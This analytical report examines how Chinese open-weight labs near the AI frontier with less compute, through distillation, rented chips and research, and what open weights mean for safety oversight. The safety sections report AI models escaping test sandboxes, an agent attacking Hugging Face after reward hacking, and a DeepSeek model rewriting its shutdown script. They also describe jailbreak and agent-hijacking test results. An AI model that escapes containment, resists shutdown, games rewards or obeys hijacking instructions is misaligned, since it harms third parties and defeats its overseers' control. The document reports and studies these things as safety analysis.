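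Changes in the supply of compute may provide a better test. Epoch AI thinks American data-centre construction and the export controls could widen the compute gap in the near term. If the gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold while the lag stayed at four months, the unexplained factor would rise from 4 to 12, and better methods at the constrained labs would be much harder to dismiss as an explanation.

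Tom's Hardware instead forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. A nine-month lag would account for all but a factor of 1.3 of a tenfold compute gap. Most of the labs' apparent ingenuity would then have come from access to those chips and outputs, since their engineers would be the same.

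## Other explanations: training on rivals' outputs, rented chips and published research

Constrained labs appear to be four times as efficient. Their own better methods could explain this, but so could training on the leader's outputs, chips that outsiders haven't counted or research that others paid for.

### What one model can learn from another

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects that labs instead collect the stronger model's written answers and train their own model to predict them.

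Training on a stronger model's outputs is a quick way to start teaching a model a new skill. A lab that wants its model to operate software, for example, can write a set of tasks, have a stronger model carry them out, and train on the transcripts. Its own model picks up the habits and reasoning steps in them. In a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts. He thinks good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

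Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with a rival's outputs. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model must make these attempts itself, so the lab has to run it on its own or rented chips, which takes most of the compute. A rival's model can help grade the attempts, but Lambert considers this messy and of little benefit. He concludes that distillation matters less as labs do more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that a stronger model's outputs are an efficient way to get a model reasoning, but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them.

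### How much compute it saves

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI lists the results, including scores on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
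| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's ability at competition mathematics but lost 22 points on science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, so judging distillation by mathematics alone would greatly overrate it.

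Evidence on broader ability is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model is noticeably worse at recalling facts. Based on examples like these, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a constrained lab needs by several times, but not by ten times.

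A threefold saving would reduce the factor that needs explaining from 4.1 to 1.4, leaving little for better methods to explain. But rich labs distil too. Lambert points out that they generate training data with models they never release, and that this once helped Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet overtake the larger Opus. Only the part of the saving that the leader doesn't share can explain why a follower is so close.

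### Allegations and denials in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

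Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. He estimated that the other two labs had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve the two labs' models meaningfully. He still did not consider it a crucial factor in what Chinese models could do.

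In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign yet (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to 151 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals.

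| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Two days before Anthropic published these figures, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already claimed in July to have information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) adds that he distinguished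 covert, industrial-scale copying from legitimate distillation.

Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, which it attributed to original changes in the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone", The Decoder reported.

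Kratsios's claim about Fable also fits poorly with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says Moonshot collected answers mainly from Opus, an older line of models. It describes only one attempt on Fable in any detail, which Z.ai abandoned. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed to K3's training.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab gained from them. Anthropic counted more than six times as many for Alibaba as for Moonshot over the same three months, yet Moonshot has the stronger model. Some exchanges also came too late to have improved the models people were comparing. Customers already had DeepSeek's V4 in July, when Anthropic recorded the 12.1 million exchanges.

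Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it competes with these labs and supports export controls. In February it argued that their progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models" and concluded that chip controls work better than they seem to. It can see the traffic on its own service, so its counts deserve more weight than its estimate of the effect, which it can't observe. Anthropic says its internal research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures. Moonshot has the opposite interest and hasn't published a version of K3 trained without outside data, which would settle how much that data helped.

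Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, almost 300,000 times in ten days in Moonshot's case. This affects how to read test scores, although nobody has alleged that the forwarding happened during a benchmark. Only Moonshot could serve K3 at launch, so early testers had no independent copy to check against. Open weights remove this problem once other companies can host them.

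If the allegations are broadly right, distillation is a response to scarcity. Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute" for labs that have money but can't get chips, and he expects Chinese labs have become very good at it. This is redirection, but it depends on a richer lab having done the original work.

### Chips that outsiders don't count

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers providers outside China, according to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Renting abroad let Chinese companies use Nvidia's best chips without importing them.

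Reliable totals are hard to find, but one abandoned deal indicates the scale. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3 an hour, that money would buy 50 to 100 million chip-hours, enough to run roughly 6,000 to 11,000 chips for a year and 18 to 36 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Those prices are for older chips; Blackwell chips cost more per hour but also do more work. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region had a surplus of computing capacity after Washington tightened its rules, which suggests that Chinese customers had been using much of it.

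There is less evidence on smuggling. The US government accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, but the short OECD entry reporting this, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), doesn't say how many. Epoch AI mentions smuggling and renting as ways for Chinese labs to get more compute but doesn't estimate either. Lambert thinks getting round a ban on using a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. The best-known stockpile figure is SemiAnalysis's unverified estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips for DeepSeek and its parent.

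If a lab had twice the compute outsiders estimated, a tenfold gap in compute would shrink to fivefold, and the factor left to explain would fall from about four to two. Moonshot, whose budget is unknown, could well be such a lab.

It is less likely to be true of Z.ai, because the R&D spending it disclosed consists mainly of fees to outside computing providers and so already includes rented chips. The comparison that gave a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 for its GLM models therefore holds, unless Z.ai paid much less per chip-hour than OpenAI did. Hidden chips also don't affect estimates for single training runs that outsiders calculate from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Renting explains how a constrained lab could train a large model, but not why the model would score well for the compute used to train it.

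### What followers learn and what leaders take back

Followers sometimes need little public information to come close to a leader's work. Google DeepMind gave only limited public information about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this with reasoning models, estimating that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculating that o1 took ten times as much.

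People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Epoch AI doubts that all of these channels together could make up for a tenfold gap, partly because rich labs also learn from others by reading academic papers and hiring from universities and smaller companies.

Some American companies have gone further and used Chinese models directly. Thinking Machines trained Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and said that about a quarter of the compute came from Kimi, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model*. Neither company leads the frontier, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which published methods they use, so outsiders don't know how much those two have taken from DeepSeek.

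The exchange should favour closed labs, because Anthropic's engineers can read DeepSeek's papers and run its models, while DeepSeek's engineers have to work out from the outside what Anthropic did. A closed lab can use every published method as well as its own, so spillovers can't account for the whole factor of four.

### The US rule of November 2026

A US rule restricting the rental of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier of these chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together towards this limit. The rule also covers intermediaries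 that train or provide models for such a company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

At the speeds DeepSeek and Meta achieved per chip, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train V3 twice, but not quite enough to pretrain V4-Pro. Training a model with GPT-5's estimated compute would take about eight years. The threshold allows experiments and serving some customers, but not training a frontier model on rented chips in a reasonable time.

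The restriction may prove partial. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and officials will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The government is taking comments until 19 January and could change the rule. But National Law Review notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for this purpose. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists six countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where most shipments of advanced chips now need a licence whoever the customer is.

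Reuters' sources describe two delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027. The same source said computing capacity within China could not make up the shortfall.

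The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's delay is a forecast of what would follow a complete cut-off, which hadn't happened. The chip rule also doesn't explain Z.ai's missed November date well, since it took effect that same month with a 90-day transition. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source attributed it partly to better defences against distillation. Size may be another reason, since GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the models Z.ai had been releasing.

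### Predictions for 2027

The possible sources of the labs' efficiency lead to different expectations about what happens once rented chips and rivals' outputs become harder to get.

| Main source of the labs' success | Expected change in 2027 | Labs most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Later or smaller models, with normal scores for the compute used | Those that train abroad, such as Moonshot |
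| Distillation | Lower scores for the compute used, above all in new skills | Those with little data of their own |
| Published research | Little change in scores for the compute used | None in particular |
| Their own inventions | Little change in scores for the compute used | None in particular |

The last two rows are the same, so we can't use the rule to distinguish labs that invent new methods from those that learn them from published research. We can only do that by tracing who discovered each method.

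We can't separate the effect of rented chips from that of distillation by looking at the lag alone, either. Effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, so a lab that loses half its compute falls about three months further behind. A lab that loses a threefold compute saving from distillation falls about five months further behind, and a lab that loses both falls about eight. If the lag grew from four months to nine, the upper end of Tom's Hardware's forecast, the cause could be the loss of distillation alone or of part of each. These estimates are upper limits, because labs will look for replacements.

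Moonshot has already been trying to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to The Business Times. It also began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. *DistillGuard* (2026) found that defences which alter a model's output are generally not enough to prevent distillation. Anthropic combines such measures with identity checks and systems that look for suspicious traffic. Reuters' sources say the defences have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot.

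The timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of defences against distillation. Anthropic tightened its defences over the summer and described further improvements in October, a month before the chip rule. The two measures also affect many of the same companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback that hurts independent labs most, because large technology companies have data from their own products. Independent labs such as Moonshot are also the ones that rent chips. A lab that loses chips has more reason to distil, so each restriction changes how much the other matters.

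DeepSeek is the best comparison for Moonshot because it owns many of its chips but is also struggling with defences against distillation, according to a report in The Information that Tom's Hardware cites. Rented chips are the most likely reason if Moonshot slows down much more than DeepSeek in 2027, and defences against distillation are if both slow down equally. Outsiders would also need to know each model's training compute, since a lab can miss a release date because it tried to train a much bigger model.

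## Safety oversight once a model's weights are public

Open-weight labs release models that match what closed labs had a few months earlier. Whether they caught up by inventing new methods, renting chips or training on rivals' outputs matters little for safety. A closed lab can monitor how people use its model, block some users, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines.

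### What a developer gives up

| Means of oversight | Closed model | Open-weight model | Who can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer tests, sometimes with governments | Still possible, but has to allow for missing safeguards | Anyone can test again after release |
| Staged access | Trusted users first, others later | Ends when the weights are published | Nobody |
| Monitoring of use | Covers all users | Covers only the developer's own service | Companies that host the model |
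| Filters around the model | Cover all users | Cover only the developer's own service | Companies that host the model |
| Refusals trained into the model | Stay in place | Come with the weights, but users can remove them | Nobody |
| Account bans | Cut a user off | Cut a user off from one service | Companies that host the model |
| Updates | Reach everyone | Reach those who install them | Hosts and users |
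| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible | Nobody |

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. AISI found that even when these safeguards were left in place, they barely interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models.

Hosting companies matter most for oversight of the largest models. Few people own the 64 linked accelerators that Kimi K3 calls for, so most users will need a host that could monitor them. But a user banned by one host can go to another, or rent the chips and run the model independently.

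A developer can briefly offer a model only on its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI, which are British and American government bodies, published a joint assessment on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and eleven days is little time to fix a serious problem, but the assessment gave the public a warning four days before the planned release.

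### Testing for the worst case

A developer can't correct its mistakes after releasing a model's weights, so it has to find out beforehand what a determined attacker could do with them. OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in hacking contests and in biology tasks related to creating threats. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss seemed to add at most a little biological capability.

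The test was much more demanding than checking how often a model refuses bad requests, but it only measured what OpenAI could get the model to do in 2025. Better training methods or tools may make the same weights more capable years later.

In a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a milder version of OpenAI's testing, one that leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that before openly releasing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

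In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model get the version without filters.

DeepSeek's policy places each model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available, and DeepSeek can release them after its ordinary safety checks. L2 models equal or beat that model but fall short of the closed frontier. They need further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from a new ethics committee. L3 models have reached the closed frontier, and DeepSeek will publish their weights only if the remaining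 risk is comfortably below its red lines.

Comparing a model with those people can already download makes some sense, because withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody. But one careless release by any lab then lowers the standard for everyone who uses this rule. Once a more dangerous open-weight model exists, DeepSeek can treat any model less dangerous than that one as L1. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has the same weakness.

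DeepSeek also decides for itself whether to release its models. The committee has at least seven members from management, product and operations as well as security, legal and policy teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Outsiders would therefore have little information for checking a release decision, though the policy requires DeepSeek to state which risks it evaluated and why it released each model.

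### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

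The Commerce Secretary presented these results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", so CAISI had a political reason to stress the contrast. Some of its benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole study. But a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to come from small choices in the set-up.

By the following summer, a different Chinese lab had narrowed part of the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models but easier than the closed American ones. At least on hijacking, Just Security seems to have been too sweeping when it claimed that no Chinese model would come close to passing a test of trustworthiness that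 included hijacking and jailbreaks.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how the request was presented. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI asked it to work through ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

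CAISI describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it left the model's trained refusals in place and relied on prompts alone.

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark, ExploitBench, used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and gave models points for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack.

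| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target program | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 on average |

The most worrying result, which is not apparent from the averages, is that K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Only a few closed models had done this before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks without help if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be much harder to attack.

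These tests also correct developers' published claims about capability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) found a lag of eight months using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public. A regulator who relied on DeepSeek's figures would overestimate the model's danger, but developers could just as easily choose safety tests that make a model look harmless.

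### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese labs, which release most of the leading open-weight models, rarely publish safety tests. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a published safety result for that model, and nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

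The count gives every model equal weight, although a small translation model needs less testing than K3. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, some of which also publish little about their minor models. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. The finding about frontier models is harder to excuse because testing matters most for them. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI had no developer results to compare with its own.

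In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville looked for incidents in the labs' technical papers. The papers describe agents that used network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging an outside organisation's systems. Colville doubts that a Chinese lab would tell the public about such a case, and neither China nor the United States has a general national rule requiring disclosure.

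Z.ai tried to disclose some of what GLM-5.3 could do by publishing a list of software flaws the model had found, but the list later disappeared from its website. Z.ai now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned hazardous information, an attacker can't get it by removing the model's refusals and has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text that could help someone create a biological threat. They then tried to teach the models this knowledge using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of safeguards, and performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

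Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3. Larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed, so the result needs testing at K3's scale before anyone relies on it.

Cyber skills are probably harder to filter out than biological knowledge, because finding flaws in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program. Chinese labs have started to reduce their models' cyber skills anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut offensive functions from Hy4 and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from training offers a good balance of cost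 and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk.

If the best open-weight models do worse on hacking tests because their developers held that ability back, a longer lag behind closed models on those tests doesn't mean that they have fallen behind in general.

Other labs changed how they release models. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned affected organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which preserves every means of control in the table but gives up the benefits of openness.

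### What openness gives in return

CAISI's tests show one benefit of open weights, which is that any competent group can download a model and check the developer's claims. The developer can't quietly change that copy between the test and a later dispute about the results. Some safety research also needs the weights because it examines what happens inside the model, not just its answers. AISI's Model Transparency team does some work of this kind. Reproducing a model from scratch also requires the training code and data, which most open-weight labs don't release.

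Outsiders can also repair an open-weight model. A company that finds a weakness can retrain its own copy at once instead of waiting for the developer. The repair helps those who install it, but anyone who wants the flawed version can keep using it.

Open weights also give users more independence, because they can keep their data on their own machines and no supplier can withdraw or alter a model they have built a product on. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford the large American labs' fees. It cites an estimate from the investment firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. That suggests these startups still depend on a small group of developers for new versions.

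Public weights also help defenders. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face, the website where many labs publish their weights. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### The closed labs' record in 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped a sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems, and broke into Hugging Face. Colville writes that OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

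That summer, Anthropic also reported that its models had attacked outside websites, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Keeping these models' weights private did not protect against what the agents did while running on the labs' own systems.

Government testers had trouble with containment too. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, as it often does to find out what a model can do. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July.

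The best-known comparable case with an open-weight model was milder. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the American security company Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a cyber-testing environment from AISI. The model found loopholes that let it reach the internet (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*), but it didn't try to attack anyone else.

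The incidents at closed labs don't show that open-weight models are safer. K3 was less capable at hacking than the closed models, and the closed labs disclosed their incidents voluntarily, while Chinese labs disclose very little. Criminals have also used open-weight models deliberately. In October 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A closed lab that detected such use could have closed the hackers' accounts, though they might have opened others.

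Closed labs did slow down after their incidents. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Liu. An open-weight lab could take both steps too, since neither involves a model that is already public. Keeping weights private lets a lab restrict a model for all its users even after release. If OpenAI discovers a dangerous ability in a model its customers are using, it can add a filter that day or switch the model off. If Moonshot discovers the same ability in K3, it can protect only the people who use its own service.

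A lab that keeps its weights private can also choose who gets a dangerous model first. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

### Months to prepare

The value of that head start depends on the capability lag. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before an open-weight model offers similar abilities without the same safeguards. It estimates this window at four to seven months for cyber tasks. An organisation that updates its important systems quarterly would get one or two rounds of repairs in that time.

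AISI estimates that open-weight models would match April's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump those two made. In July, K3 failed to take full control of any of the 41 targets, which suggests that open-weight models were not yet close. Defenders still can't plan on a longer delay, because they may not learn that open-weight models have caught up until the weights are public.

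The window also helps only the organisations that can use it. Mythos Preview went to a chosen group, and a small hospital or local council outside that group has to wait for its software suppliers to find the flaws, release fixes and persuade customers to install them.

### What cheap inference changes

AISI also found that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would cover 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro.

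Repeated attempts can make up for an unreliable model. If K3 had a one in ten chance of completing the attack and each attempt were independent, ten further attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and twenty an 88 per cent chance. One success is too little evidence to estimate the actual rate reliably. On a live network, each failure might also alert the defenders. Cheap attempts don't help with a step that the model can't do at all, so V4-Pro's low price probably adds less to the threat than these figures suggest.

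Closed models can also be cheap. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the spring of 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher, so CAISI's comparison shows a much smaller cost advantage than AISI's does. An attacker who chose GPT-5.4 mini might spend a little more or less, but would need an account that OpenAI can monitor and close.

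## Rules based on compute and on release

Developers release far more models than any regulator could test, so a law has to pick out the ones that need attention. Most AI laws do this with a training-compute threshold, which triggers duties for any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Compute also tracks capability, at least roughly and for a while.

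In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expected most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the developers who spend most on compute, so overseeing those few companies would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They gave AlphaFold as an exception, because it took only about 10²⁰ FLOP and similar protein-prediction tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

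The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

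### How a threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The table shows how much compute it would take later at two published rates of efficiency growth: the usual estimate of a factor of 3 a year, and Scher's median of a factor of 16 a year for followers catching up.

| | At 3 times a year | At 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
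| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² |

The compute needed for the capability falls below California's threshold almost immediately. It falls below the EU's after about 25 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. A capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need less than 10²³ after two years at the faster rate. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough minimum for calling something a general-purpose model.

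The faster rate includes distillation, so it applies only when a stronger model already exists to learn from. It describes how much compute later models need to match a capability, and the first model with that capability may still exceed the compute threshold. Limits on compute probably won't stop efficiency gains from weakening the threshold, since Barnett found that many efficiency methods took little compute to develop.

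The problem is already visible in current models. The DeepSeek figures below are calculated from its published parameter and token counts. The rest are Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (pretraining only) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | No |
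| Largest Chinese models | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The Act also counts post-training, so 3 per cent more compute would put V4-Pro over the threshold. California makes no exception for open weights, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had an estimated training compute above 10²⁶. Those models include Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

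ChinaTalk adds that FLOP counts understate the ability of mixture-of-experts models, because these models need less computation than equally capable dense ones.

### More actors and stronger leaders

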